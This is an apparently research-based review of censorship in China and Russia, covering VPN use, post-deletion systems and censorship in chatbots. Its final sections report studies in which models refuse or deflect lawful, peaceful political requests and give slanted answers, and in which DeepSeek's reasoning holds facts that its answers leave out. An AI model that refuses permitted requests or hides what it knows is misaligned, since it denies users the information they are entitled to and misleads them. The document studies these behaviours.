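On 29 September 2014, the third day of large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland, possibly to keep out photographs of the protests. Most of Instagram's Chinese users were there to follow celebrities and see their own friends' pictures. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October that carried a location in mainland China. Because the block was complete, anyone who posted from the mainland afterward must have used an evasion tool.

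After China blocked Instagram, the average number of people posting each day in Hobbs and Roberts's sample fell by almost half, from 6,368 to 3,376. Some of those who stayed may already have had a VPN, but the download charts suggest that many did not. VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on 28 September to the sixth the next day. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got past the firewall to stay on Instagram. They call this a rough calculation, since it rests on guesses about how many people used the site and how many tagged their location.

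A VPN that opens Instagram also opens everything else the firewall blocks. On the day China blocked Instagram, people in China opened new Twitter accounts at more than six times the usual rate. Chinese Wikipedia pages that the firewall had individually blocked received about 160,000 extra views, and over the next days readers turned to pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and past Communist Party leaders. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect because people get an evasion tool to keep using something they are used to, and then come across material the state has censored for years.

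The Hong Kong protests alone do not seem to explain the surge. They had started three days before the block, and Twitter use in mainland China had not risen much in the first two. It also did not jump in Hong Kong, where people had the strongest reason to follow events. The gateway effect differs from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it. In this case, fewer people used Instagram after the block than before.

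The newcomers did not join Twitter for politics. Almost 80 per cent of the first accounts they followed were entertainers or sports figures, and only 1 per cent of their first ten tweets mentioned politics in Hong Kong, compared with 3 per cent for established users. But by their second day, they mentioned it about as often as established users did.

Some of that interest lasted. When the dissident and Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, Hobbs and Roberts looked up when the people discussing him in Chinese had joined Twitter. About three times as many as expected had joined in the week after the Instagram block, because about six times as many people as usual had signed up that week. Each of those newcomers was roughly half as likely as an ordinary new user to be discussing Liu three years later.

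The Chinese government may have reacted to the surge. VPN users in China began to report trouble connecting in November 2014, and the government reportedly upgraded the firewall in January 2015. The timing fits, but Hobbs and Roberts can't tell whether the surge prompted the upgrade.

### The Wuhan lockdown

Governments can avoid the gateway effect by not blocking popular sites, but they cannot control when an epidemic leads people to get around censorship. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, studied the first months of the pandemic, when official news sources were slow to acknowledge the outbreak and people badly wanted to know more.

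China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020. The number of people posting on Twitter in Chinese from mainland China immediately rose 40 per cent, then settled at about 10 per cent above its level before the lockdown. If Twitter had 3.2 million users in China, as an earlier estimate suggested, that lasting increase amounts to about 320,000 people. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, activity doubled and was still at that level a month later.

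Boredom could instead explain the rise in Twitter use, because people stuck at home spend more time online. The researchers checked this against movement data from the Chinese map service Baidu. Twitter use rose most where people had stopped moving around, which is consistent with boredom, but it stayed high later, when reduced movement no longer explained it.

The team sorted 5,000 accounts popular with users in China into categories and compared their new followers from the mainland with those from Hong Kong to find out what the newcomers read. Foreign news organisations, citizen journalists and political activists gained far more mainland followers than expected from earlier trends. State media gained a little, and entertainers lost slightly. A year later, 88 to 90 per cent of the new mainland followers still followed the sensitive accounts.

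Chang and colleagues used Wikipedia to compare countries, counting page views in Chinese and in four other languages whose main countries had early outbreaks but did not block the site. Iran is especially useful because it had once blocked particular Persian pages and then stopped. In the table, the first column of figures compares total views during lockdown with December 2019. The other columns show how much more or less each group of pages gained in views than the rest of Wikipedia in the same language.

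| Language | All pages | Current leaders | Past leaders | Pages censored individually in the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +9% | +86% | +42% | +15% |
| Persian | +42% | −9% | −18% | −16% |
| Russian | +23% | +73% | −10% | – |
| German | +16% | +136% | +21% | – |
| Italian | +47% | +229% | +17% | – |

In most of these countries, people looked up the politicians handling the crisis. Readers of Chinese Wikipedia also looked up past leaders and pages the state had singled out for blocking, such as Tiananmen and the artist Ai Weiwei. On Persian Wikipedia, interest in the formerly blocked pages fell relative to other pages. Pages on past leaders also gained some views on German and Italian Wikipedia, but in short bursts that didn't coincide with the lockdowns.

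The Wikipedia evidence is weaker than the Twitter evidence in one respect, because the site's counts show readers' language but not their country. The Chinese figures therefore include people in Taiwan or abroad. The Twitter data include locations and support the same conclusion.

Nobody knows how this reading affected people's opinions. Surveys in China found that support for the Communist Party rose during the pandemic, when more people than usual had access to censored news. People may have approved of how the government handled the virus. Foreign news organisations were also reporting how badly the United States was coping, which may have made China's government look better. Or some respondents may have given the answers they thought were safe.

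### Russia in 2025 and 2026

VPN use in Russia is far higher than the estimates for China. In the first quarter of 2025, 47.7 per cent of Russian internet users told the research company GWI that they had used a VPN, according to VPNLab's *VPN usage by country 2026* (2026). That was the highest share of any country in the survey, and the worldwide figure was 23.1 per cent. The survey counted any VPN, including one for work, so it overstates how many people were evading censorship.

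It also predates the harshest restrictions. In 2026 Russia cut off or slowed more of the foreign apps people relied on, including WhatsApp and Telegram. In March, Russians downloaded the five most popular VPNs from the Google Play store 9.2 million times, 14 times as often as in March 2025. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026), a Reuters report, cites this figure from a Moscow consultancy via the newspaper *Kommersant*.

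The number of VPN downloads can differ from the number of users. Antipov (2026), in *VPN как коммунальный платёж*, reports that Russians keep several VPNs at once and have added more as blocking has got worse, so one person may account for several downloads. They also share access keys with relatives, who may not appear in the store's figures. A June 2026 survey is a better indication of how attached people are to their VPNs. Only 10 per cent said they would give theirs up, according to CNews' *MAR Consult* (2026).

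The reasons resemble those in the Instagram case. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the authorities rarely interfered with foreign apps, so Russians had years of contacts and habits on services that they then lost. Using a VPN is legal. The state offers a substitute, a messaging app called MAX, but many people suspect it could be used to track them, which its owner denies. One Moscow designer told Reuters she keeps MAX on a second phone, and sources close to the Kremlin said even loyal officials do the same and use VPNs.

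The government has responded by making VPNs more of a nuisance. Since April 2026, banks, government offices and large online shops have turned away visitors who have a VPN switched on, so people have to keep turning it on and off. The digital ministry also wants to make mobile internet much more expensive for VPN users, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). Eckel's *Russia Wants To Build a State-Run VPN. What Could Go Wrong?* describes a proposal for a state-run VPN as an attempt to co-opt the tool. All of this is friction in Roberts's sense, but Russians almost certainly notice it.

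Vladimir Putin's approval rating in the state pollster's surveys fell from 75.1 per cent in February 2026 to 65.6 per cent in April, and had recovered only to about 67 per cent by June. Observers partly blame the internet restrictions, along with rising prices, higher taxes and weariness with the war. If they are right, people were angry about losing their apps and going days without mobile internet, which is different from changing their minds because of what they read through a VPN. No Russian study comparable to Chen and Yang's separates these two effects.

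When a state cuts the internet connection itself, VPN use is a poor guide to what people want. A VPN needs a working link to a server abroad, which most Iranians did not have during the shutdown between February and May 2026, so low VPN use in those months would not mean low demand. The need for a link also explains why an Iranian official was so worried about Starlink, which gives people one that the state does not control.

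### When friction holds

Friction works best where people have never formed the habit of using what the state blocks. The Beijing students had grown up with Chinese search engines, video sites and social networks, and nearly half of those who got a free VPN without encouragement never activated it. A government is more likely to keep that habit from forming if it blocks gradually and provides an alternative. China did this with Google, slowing it for about four years before blocking it completely in 2014.

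Hobbs and Roberts told the Open Technology Fund that a block is more likely to backfire when it is sudden, when the site is addictive and hard to replace, when the tool used to get around the block also opens other censored material, and when people are unlikely to be punished for evading it. A ruler can change some of these conditions in advance. But sudden blocks usually come during protests, when officials decide that stopping a few pictures now is worth creating more VPN users later. In 2014 that may have been sensible, since the protests did not spread to the mainland.

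The Chinese studies provide little evidence about the effect of punishment, because the government mostly left individual VPN users alone. A state that jailed them would presumably weaken the gateway effect, but it would have to find them, and it would be threatening many people who only wanted to see their friends' photos.

People who start reading blocked material tend to continue. Many of the students kept reading without payment, and most of the new Twitter followers were still following a year after the lockdown. So each crisis can somewhat increase the number of people who know how to get around the firewall, unless the government makes evasion harder afterwards.

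### Whether AI assistants change demand or access

The Chinese data come from 2014 to 2020, before anyone could ask a chatbot about the news, but they can still help in judging what AI assistants might do.

An assistant could talk someone through installing a VPN or fixing one that has stopped working. That would be useful in a country like Russia, where people already want to get past the blocks and the state keeps breaking their tools. It would probably do little in China, since setting up the software was never the main problem for the students. An assistant that searched foreign news and summarised it in Chinese would save its user more effort. But China blocks foreign assistants along with the news sites, and its domestic ones have to follow the government's rules.

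Lack of demand is the harder problem, because a chatbot mostly answers what people ask, and people who have never heard of an event don't ask about it. The students in Chen and Yang's experiment who received only the VPN could search all of Google and Wikipedia, but they hardly used either to look for sensitive news. A chatbot might do better if it raised such events unprompted, for instance by mentioning the 2014 protests to someone planning a trip to Hong Kong. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with an uncensored chatbot in place of the VPN.

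Blocking AI assistants could also create a gateway effect. If a state suddenly blocked an assistant that people used every day for work or study, they would have a strong reason to get a VPN, much as Instagram's users did. China reduced that risk by blocking such services in 2023, before most people depended on them. A government that blocked a popular foreign assistant now, after allowing it for years, would take a much bigger risk.

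## Deleting posts: from human censors to automated filters

The companies that run Chinese sites, rather than the firewall, do the censoring on them. The law requires this, and the companies pay for it themselves.

### The duty to censor

Batke and Edelson explain that a company in China is liable for illegal posts on its site even if it did not know they were illegal. The law's list of illegal content is long and vague. Officials send orders about particular events but no complete list of forbidden words, so each company writes its own. Batke and Edelson think this suits the government, because a company that has to guess may delete borderline posts too, whereas with an official list it could delete only what was listed and still claim to have obeyed.

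A company that misjudges what to censor can lose its business. Fanfou, China's earliest microblogging site, was offline for 16 months in 2009–10 after its users posted about riots in Xinjiang, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists. In 2016, after an article calling on Xi Jinping to step down appeared on a site called Watching News, the authorities arrested the staff and suspended the company, according to the Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025). Officials also test how commercial platforms respond to forbidden material. In 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, hired a research institute to build a system that posts such material on them.

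But a site that deletes too much loses users. In January 2013 journalists at the newspaper *Southern Weekly* accused a propaganda official of having their New Year editorial rewritten, and their readers protested on Weibo. In leaked shift logs obtained by CPJ, Weibo's managers told censors "Do not overkill" and instructed them mainly to stop people sharing posts about the dispute, and to hide only extreme attacks on the party and calls for protest.

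### Two stages of review

Posts pass through two stages of censorship, as King and colleagues found when they submitted 1,200 posts in 2013. In the first stage, software compares the text with a list of keywords and either publishes the post at once or holds it for a censor. The sites held 40 per cent of the researchers' posts, and 63 per cent of those never appeared, which is about a quarter of all the posts submitted. All the posts were about current events, many of them political, and the share for ordinary chat must be far lower. In the second stage, censors read the posts that the software has let through and delete some of them.

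*The Velocity of Censorship* (Zhu, Phipps and colleagues, 2013) found that Weibo used three versions of the first stage in August 2012. It rejected some posts with a message saying that they broke the rules. It delayed others and blamed "server data synchronization". One such delay lasted more than five hours because the post contained "falun", part of the name of a banned religious group. Weibo published a third group of posts so that only the writer could see them, a form of friction that is hard to notice. Batke and Edelson report that many Chinese platforms were hiding their censorship from users by 2023.

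The keyword filters used as the first stage in the 2013 experiment were very inaccurate. They held posts about protests only slightly more often than other posts. They also held posts praising the government slightly more often than posts attacking it, apparently because people who praised a new anti-corruption policy often used the word "corruption". Human readers then corrected the errors.

Government-run sites held back the most posts. An employee there could lose their job for missing a single post about a protest, while the owners of private sites wanted to publish as much as they could.

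### Protests and complaints

Many researchers used to assume that Chinese censors mainly removed criticism of the state. In 2013, King and colleagues tested this against another explanation, that censors remove posts about events with "collective action potential". They counted an event as having this potential if it involved an offline protest or crowd, concerned someone who had organised one before, or stirred up nationalism of a kind that had led to protests in the past.

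The team collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the one-child policy to a video game, and found 87 bursts of discussion. It traced each burst to an event and compared the rate at which censors deleted posts during the burst with the rate at other times. The deletion rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points for events with collective action potential, according to Lantern's summary. It fell by 1 point for government policies and by 4 for other news.

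The 2014 paper tested the same idea with an experiment. The researchers had native speakers write posts for and against the government about events then in the news, including a village protest over land taken for a golf course and a clash in Xinjiang that killed 24 people. Posts about these events were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about topics such as a rental tax. Taking the government's side made no clear difference.

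Even when posts were about Xi Jinping, censors did not clearly target criticism. After he queued for steamed buns at a Beijing shop in December 2013, researchers tracked 82,280 posts about the visit. Censors deleted 18 per cent of the critical posts and 14 per cent of the supportive ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The result depends partly on the definition of collective action. One of the four collective action events in the experiment was an album by Ai Weiwei about his time in prison, which counted because he had organised people before. A sceptic could describe the deletion of posts about the album as silencing a critic.

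In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) raise a different objection. The Chinese government invites public comment on some policies, so some of the criticism that censors leave up was invited. Censors might still delete uninvited criticism. This objection is weaker against the 2014 experiment, where some critical posts were about matters on which governments don't invite comment, such as the investigation of a provincial vice-governor.

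A former Weibo censor gave a different account in the Reuters report *At Sina Weibo's censorship hub, China's Little Brothers cleanse online chatter* (Li and Rajagopalan, 2013). He said he and his colleagues deleted political posts most often, especially criticism of the government. Both accounts could be true. If people write far more complaints than posts about protests, censors can delete more complaints in total while deleting a smaller share of them than of protest posts. The 2013 study also left out microblogs like Weibo.

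Chinese censorship may have changed since then. In 2023, platforms removed official cremation figures that contradicted the government's count of COVID-19 deaths. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150, and WeChat blocked even private jokes about the conversation, as Law describes. Neither subject was likely to lead people to gather in crowds. These are only two cases, but they suggest the pattern from 2011 and 2013 no longer describes everything censors remove.

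### How fast Weibo deleted posts

To time deletions to the minute, Zhu and colleagues checked about 3,500 Weibo accounts once a minute from 20 July to 8 September 2012. They had started with 25 users who wrote about sensitive topics, then added people whom those users often reposted. When a post vanished, they requested it again. The error message "permission denied" appeared only for posts that Weibo had removed, which made up 4.5 per cent of the 2.38 million posts in the study. Another 8.3 per cent disappeared with a message that could also mean the user had deleted them.

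Nearly 30 per cent of Weibo's removals came within half an hour of posting, and about 90 per cent within a day. Removals peaked between five and ten minutes after a post went up.

Censors could work this fast partly because they did not have to find every post separately. Once they found one, they usually deleted its reposts within minutes. They also searched old posts for newly banned phrases. At about 3.25 a.m. on 27 July, 44 posts containing "37 people", all two to five days old, disappeared within five minutes. The number appears to refer to deaths in that month's Beijing rainstorms.

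Weibo also seems to have watched certain people, because it deleted posts faster when the user had already lost more of them. This is weaker evidence, since those users might have used more of the banned words. The team chose people who were censored often, so its deletion rates do not apply to Weibo as a whole.

### How many people it takes

Zhu and colleagues argued that Weibo must have been using software by calculating how many people it would need without any. Users wrote about 70,000 posts a minute. If one person can read 50 posts a minute, 1,400 people would have to be reading at any moment, or 4,200 workers over three eight-hour shifts a day.

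Weibo actually had about 150 censors, with 40 on a shift, according to the former employees who spoke to Li and Rajagopalan. Software scanned every post first, and censors processed about 3 million a day. Users were writing about 100 million, so the software was passing on roughly 3 per cent. The number of workers needed is then

posts per minute × share passed on ÷ posts one person reads per minute × shifts per day.

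If the filter passes 3 per cent of posts on to human censors, the work requires 70,000 × 0.03 ÷ 50 × 3, or 126 workers. The table shows how this number changes with the assumptions. Wages are 3,000 yuan a month, as at Weibo in 2013.

| Share passed to people | Posts read per minute | People reading at once | Workers needed | Monthly wages (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 1,400 | 4,200 | 12.6 million |
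| 3% | 50 | 42 | 126 | 378,000 |
| 3% | 10 | 210 | 630 | 1.89 million |
| 1% | 10 | 70 | 210 | 630,000 |

All four rows assume that posts arrive at a steady rate day and night, that one person reads each post once, and that nobody takes a break or a day off. They leave out managers, software costs, and the consequences of missed posts.

The second row comes close to what Weibo did. With forty people on duty around the clock, each reading 3,000 posts an hour, the team would read 2.9 million posts a day, almost exactly the reported figure. The real staff was a little larger than 126 because people take days off.

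A simple keyword filter had already cut the number of censors needed to read posts by about 97 per cent in 2012, before large language models existed. This reduction depends heavily on reading speed. A censor who has to think about a joke or watch a video can't get through 50 posts a minute. A reviewer at a large Chinese search engine said in 2024 that front-line staff checked more than 10,000 items a day, about a third of what a Weibo censor got through in a ten-hour shift in 2013. If software takes over the easy cases, the cases left for people will probably take longer.

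In CPJ's *Read and delete*, a former Weibo employee recalled that the company had planned programs to handle complex censorship decisions but dropped the plans mainly because employing people was cheaper. CPJ could not verify his account.

### What a commercial system is good at

Large companies now sell their filters to smaller ones. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, surveys this market. Baidu's product scans text, images, audio and video, blocks or slows what it scores as risky, and sends borderline cases to human reviewers. Tencent's product gives users risk scores based on their behaviour and can check group chats in workplace software. Much of this description comes from the companies' own marketing, which is a poor guide to the products' accuracy.

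Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, tested one such system, which a leading Chinese internet company had developed and put on sale. They used several sets of real data to compare its decisions with those of human-led censorship, and to study how disguised keywords affected it and how it responded to collective action and other political threats.

Cao and colleagues found that the system's decisions differed notably from those of human censors. A company that bought it to replace its censors would therefore be taking a risk, since the company is liable for whatever the system misses. The researchers conclude that the system is better at profiling users on a large scale and sorting content into categories than at copying human censors, which makes it useful for other kinds of information control.

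Censors profiled users before these products existed. A former Weibo employee told CPJ that his department put well-known critics of the government in a group called "sensitive VIP". Censors read everything these critics posted immediately after publication, whether or not it contained a banned word. The department put ordinary people who often complained in a separate group. It also sent the Beijing police a list of the posts it had deleted, and a manager once said the police needed the list to arrest people.

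A user profile makes a weak filter more useful, because a company can assign its few human readers to the users most likely to cause trouble. Profiles can also help the government find those users. Batke and Edelson cite a 2021 study which found that a user's influence and the number of reposts matter more than what the post said when companies report users to the authorities. Software that sorts millions of accounts cheaply could make such users much easier to find, even if it is bad at deciding which posts to delete.

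### Coded language

Chinese makes it easy to evade a list of banned words, because many characters sound the same or look alike. People wrote "river crab" (*héxiè*) for "harmonious", the official slogan that had become slang for censorship. They wrote characters meaning "eye field" for the similar-looking word for freedom. During calls for protest in 2011, people used "McDonald's" and "combo No. 3" as code for planning a gathering.

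Censors could ban each new term once they noticed it, but banning ordinary words sent them more harmless posts. Weibo's list grew from 2,000 terms to more than 10,000 in about two years, according to a former employee, and "McDonald's" stayed on it until the end of 2012. He thought the censors did their work less well because of the extra posts.

Batke and Edelson report that in 2015, posts that replaced sensitive words with homophones (words that sound the same) stayed online three times longer. By 2021, Baidu and Tencent were checking for homophones, which removed most of that advantage. WeChat had begun scanning images by 2017, so putting the text in a picture was no longer a reliable way to avoid deletion either.

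New terms still get past the filters for a while. In *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (Global Issues, 2026), an interviewee says that Chinese companies employ thousands of people to find new memes and feed them into the filters. Weibo likewise studied the posts of its group of habitual complainers to learn how they avoided its word list.

Language models probably shorten this delay. A model can work out from the rest of a sentence that "eye field" makes no sense there, which a list of words cannot do. The best models of late 2026 would presumably recognise most puns without help. They would still have trouble recognising an innocent phrase that people had started using as code that morning. But once a censor spotted the phrase, adding one line to the model's instructions could be enough for the model to catch it.

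Coded language also hinders the people who use it. The more obscure a phrase is, the fewer people understand it, and a call to protest works only if many people do.

### Why companies still hire reviewers

Companies have started using language models to read some online content. A leaked dataset described in China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) contains instructions for a model to sort content into categories for public opinion monitoring, which tracks what people say about sensitive topics. Many companies employ thousands of people to meet the government's demands for this monitoring.

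Using a model to read every post need not be expensive. Suppose each post, together with the instructions, comes to 300 tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for their models. At an assumed price of 10 US cents per million tokens for a small model, reading Weibo's 100 million posts a day would cost about $90,000 a month. Paying 4,200 people to do it at 2025 salaries would cost $1.8 million to $3.5 million a month.

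The saving disappears in a comparison with Weibo's actual practice, because the 126 readers in the table would cost $53,000 to $106,000 a month at those salaries, about the same as the model. At this price, the reason to use a model would be that it interprets posts better than a keyword filter.

Companies were still hiring reviewers in 2025. Ryan and colleagues looked at 100 job advertisements from that year, most of which offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan ($420–840) a month. Employers asked for "political acumen" and an ability to spot online trends. They also expected reviewers to help improve the software by reporting harmless posts it had flagged and forbidden posts it had missed. Managers, who earned 10,000 to 20,000 yuan, also spent much of their time on the software.

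Reviewers remain partly because the rules keep changing. A model can apply a rule to millions of posts, but after an unexpected event, someone has to decide what the rule is, and a company that gets it wrong may be shut down. Law gives another reason: frightened people write less openly and leave fewer examples for software to learn from.

The advertisements are weaker evidence of what AI can't do. They show that companies wanted reviewers in 2025, when models were much less capable, and hiring reviewers at these salaries is an inexpensive precaution. Ryan and colleagues expect companies to need fewer reviewers as the technology improves.

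### Which costs have fallen

Of the costs of censoring posts, the cost of initial screening has fallen most. Small companies have also saved money because they can buy a filter from Baidu or Tencent instead of building their own. Software can now check pictures and live video that once needed a human reviewer.

Even so, total spending on censors may have risen. The Open Technology Fund found more than 1.7 million job advertisements with censorship duties between 2015 and 2022. In the early years, censorship was usually a small part of an editor's or website manager's job. By 2018 most of these jobs were full-time. Video platforms were among the biggest employers, and ByteDance reportedly had more than 3,000 censors in one city in 2019.

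Companies kept costs down mainly by paying low wages. Full-time censors earned over 1,000 yuan a month less than people in similar jobs, and companies moved much of the work to cheaper inland cities such as Chengdu. The researchers found no evidence that advances in text or image analysis had a significant effect on hiring. Job advertisements include openings left by people who quit, so they don't show how many censors companies employed. The data also end in 2022, just as language models were becoming widely available.

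### What still gets through

In the 2012 study, about 70 per cent of the posts that Weibo eventually removed stayed up for at least half an hour, during which a post can reach many people. Ryan and colleagues say current filters act within seconds. Filters that fast would prevent much of this exposure for subjects the censors already know about.

Deletion also reduces discussion without ending it. Pan and a colleague, Zhang, built software in 2019 that searched Chinese social media for posts about protests and other collective action offline. Censorship had little effect on how many such posts the software could find, according to *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2021). That is compatible with the earlier finding that censors target these posts, because a researcher can learn of a protest from the few posts that remain, while organisers need thousands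 of people to see the news in time. Zhang and Pan warned that their system would miss events in Tibet and Xinjiang, where controls are stricter.

Software processes the languages of those regions poorly. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and other large commercial Chinese models were weak in Uyghur and Tibetan because the market for those languages is small. Companies were advertising for reviewers who could read both languages. The state is also funding work to close this gap. A government-funded laboratory in Beijing is developing models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean to monitor public opinion, and in June 2025 the city of Lhasa announced a project to promote Tibetan-language models.

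Companies deliberately leave up some posts that the state wants deleted, because they want to keep their users. Better software would let them delete exactly as much as they think they must.

Sudden events remain the hardest to censor. When the Communist Party removed the politician Bo Xilai from his posts in 2012, about 100 Weibo censors worked for 24 hours without stopping. Software can handle that volume now, but it may not recognise a new form of protest. Law gives the example of demonstrators against COVID-19 restrictions who held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a keyword filter to match.

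## Chatbots trained or instructed to censor

A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so the company that runs it can shape the answer before anyone sees it, whereas social media censors remove what people have already written. Chinese law requires companies to do this. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), rules in force since August 2023 prohibit chatbots from producing content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, and require companies to pass a security assessment before releasing a chatbot to the public. In 2024, 238 services completed the required registration.

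### Where censorship enters a model

A company can censor a chatbot at each of three stages. First, the large language model behind the chatbot learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In a second round of training, people or programs grade the model's answers, and the company adjusts it to produce more of the kind of answers the company wants. The company then puts the model behind an app or website, where other software can check users' messages and the model's replies.

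The state has already censored much of the Chinese text that models learn from, as Pan pointed out to Truex. A model cannot describe an event that is missing from its training text. Companies then have to filter the text again. Ryan and colleagues describe a 2025 national standard that requires companies to exclude any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". Companies must also check at least 4,000 items from each collection by hand, and 96 per cent of those must pass.

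The second round of training teaches a model to refuse. The standard requires companies to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. A model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on forbidden subjects, but fewer than 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The government therefore limits excessive censorship too, which it never did for social media posts. A set of test questions that a Fudan University laboratory helped to publish in 2024 gives an example of a forbidden question, "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?", which it lists as a violation of socialist values.

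Filters in the app act on the conversation. Pan told Truex that she was using the DeepSeek chatbot to plan a relative's trip to the Great Wall when the conversation reached a section associated with Mao Zedong. The app deleted the whole chat, including the ticket prices and opening times she wanted.

### Separating the filter from the model

A user who gets no answer usually can't tell whether the model or the company's filter is responsible. But some Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can run those models without the filter. Ryan and colleagues did this in 2025 to separate the model's censorship from the filter's. They showed several models about 200 images, 160 of them on 12 sensitive topics such as the Tiananmen massacre, and asked what each image meant. They asked in English and in Chinese, using both the simplified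 characters of mainland China and the traditional ones of Taiwan and Hong Kong.

On Alibaba's own international service, the company's Qwen3 VL model answered fewer than 30 per cent of the prompts with sensitive images. A filter stopped most of the rest and returned error messages about inappropriate content. On an American company's servers, the same model answered 98 per cent of the English prompts, 80 per cent of those in simplified Chinese and 65 per cent of those in traditional Chinese. Almost all the remaining failures were refusals that the model wrote itself, so some of the censorship was probably in its weights. GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, answered nearly everything on American servers, but Zhipu's own service blocked every image of party leaders.

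Alibaba's filter was crude and also blocked 15 per cent of the images in a comparison group that mostly showed protests elsewhere, such as Black Lives Matter marches. Without the filter, Qwen described all of them.

The answers in these tests may differ from what people in China see. The team couldn't use servers there, because access requires a Chinese phone number or a business account. It also told each model its own name and developer, which may have made the Chinese models more cautious. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that Chinese models aimed at foreign users differed from those aimed at the domestic market.

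Other researchers have looked for censorship inside the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to agreement with the Chinese government's positions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1's censorship carries over to smaller models that developers train on its answers.

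### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and early 2025. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages, and asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 3 per cent of the time.

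The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution alone does not explain the Chinese models' refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only one of the four released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its lower refusal rate.

Some answers were false. One Chinese model described the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses did not include the key facts.

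These figures allow a rough estimate of leakage. If DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of the time and got the key facts wrong another 22 per cent, it gave usable answers the remaining 42 per cent of the time, the equivalent of about 61 questions. Even if those included all 30 of the less sensitive questions, DeepSeek gave usable answers to about 31 of the 115 sensitive ones, or 27 per cent. People using the DeepSeek app probably got fewer answers, because it has software that deletes chats, which Pan and Xu avoided by connecting to the model directly.

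Liu and colleagues studied more recent models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max from China and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from the United States. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some asked for help organising other people, for example to sign a petition, and others asked only for help expressing an opinion. Half of the requests supported the government and half opposed it. They then changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request was about China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The table shows the percentage of English requests that the models refused.

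| Request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1 | 22.9 |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5 | 0.3 |
| Organising others | 59.7 | 15.0 |
| Expressing an opinion | 32.6 | 0.5 |

Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and recommended official channels.

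The Chinese models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 24 per cent of requests to express support. King and colleagues found a similar pattern in deleted posts. But the models also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, the kind of criticism that censors in 2011 often left up. When the researchers asked the models to classify requests instead of helping with them, three of the four could tell the difference, recognising 95 per cent of the criticism as involving no organising.

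Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may refuse too much because the state punishes them for refusing too little, though the experiment can't confirm this. If so, the ruler loses some of the information that complaints provide, unless officials read the chat logs.

### From refusing to slanting

Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing and can look elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected more often, for instance with heavily qualified advice. Deflections made up 23 per cent of the political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English. A study that counts only refusals will therefore underestimate censorship in Chinese.

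Slanted answers are even harder to notice. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine fairly small downloadable models with sensitive images and questions, and collected 21,708 answers. Two AI judges, checked against human experts, recorded refusals separately from answers that promoted the government's account, such as those calling the detention camps in Xinjiang "vocational training centers". Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of a slanted answer, for the American and European models as well as the Chinese ones.

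Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, refusals became rarer and slanted answers more common. Alibaba may not have intended this, since the later models were also larger and the last one had a different design. The change still helps a censor, because making information harder to get works best when people don't notice it.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning sometimes contained facts about sensitive topics that were missing from its final answer. A company can keep users from seeing these facts by hiding the reasoning.

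### American models and foreign rulers

American models, like Chinese ones, refuse more often when a request concerns an authoritarian state. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the American models refused 23 per cent of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what to remove from its platforms, found a similar pattern across more countries in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It tested ten models in March 2026, eight from American companies and two from DeepSeek.

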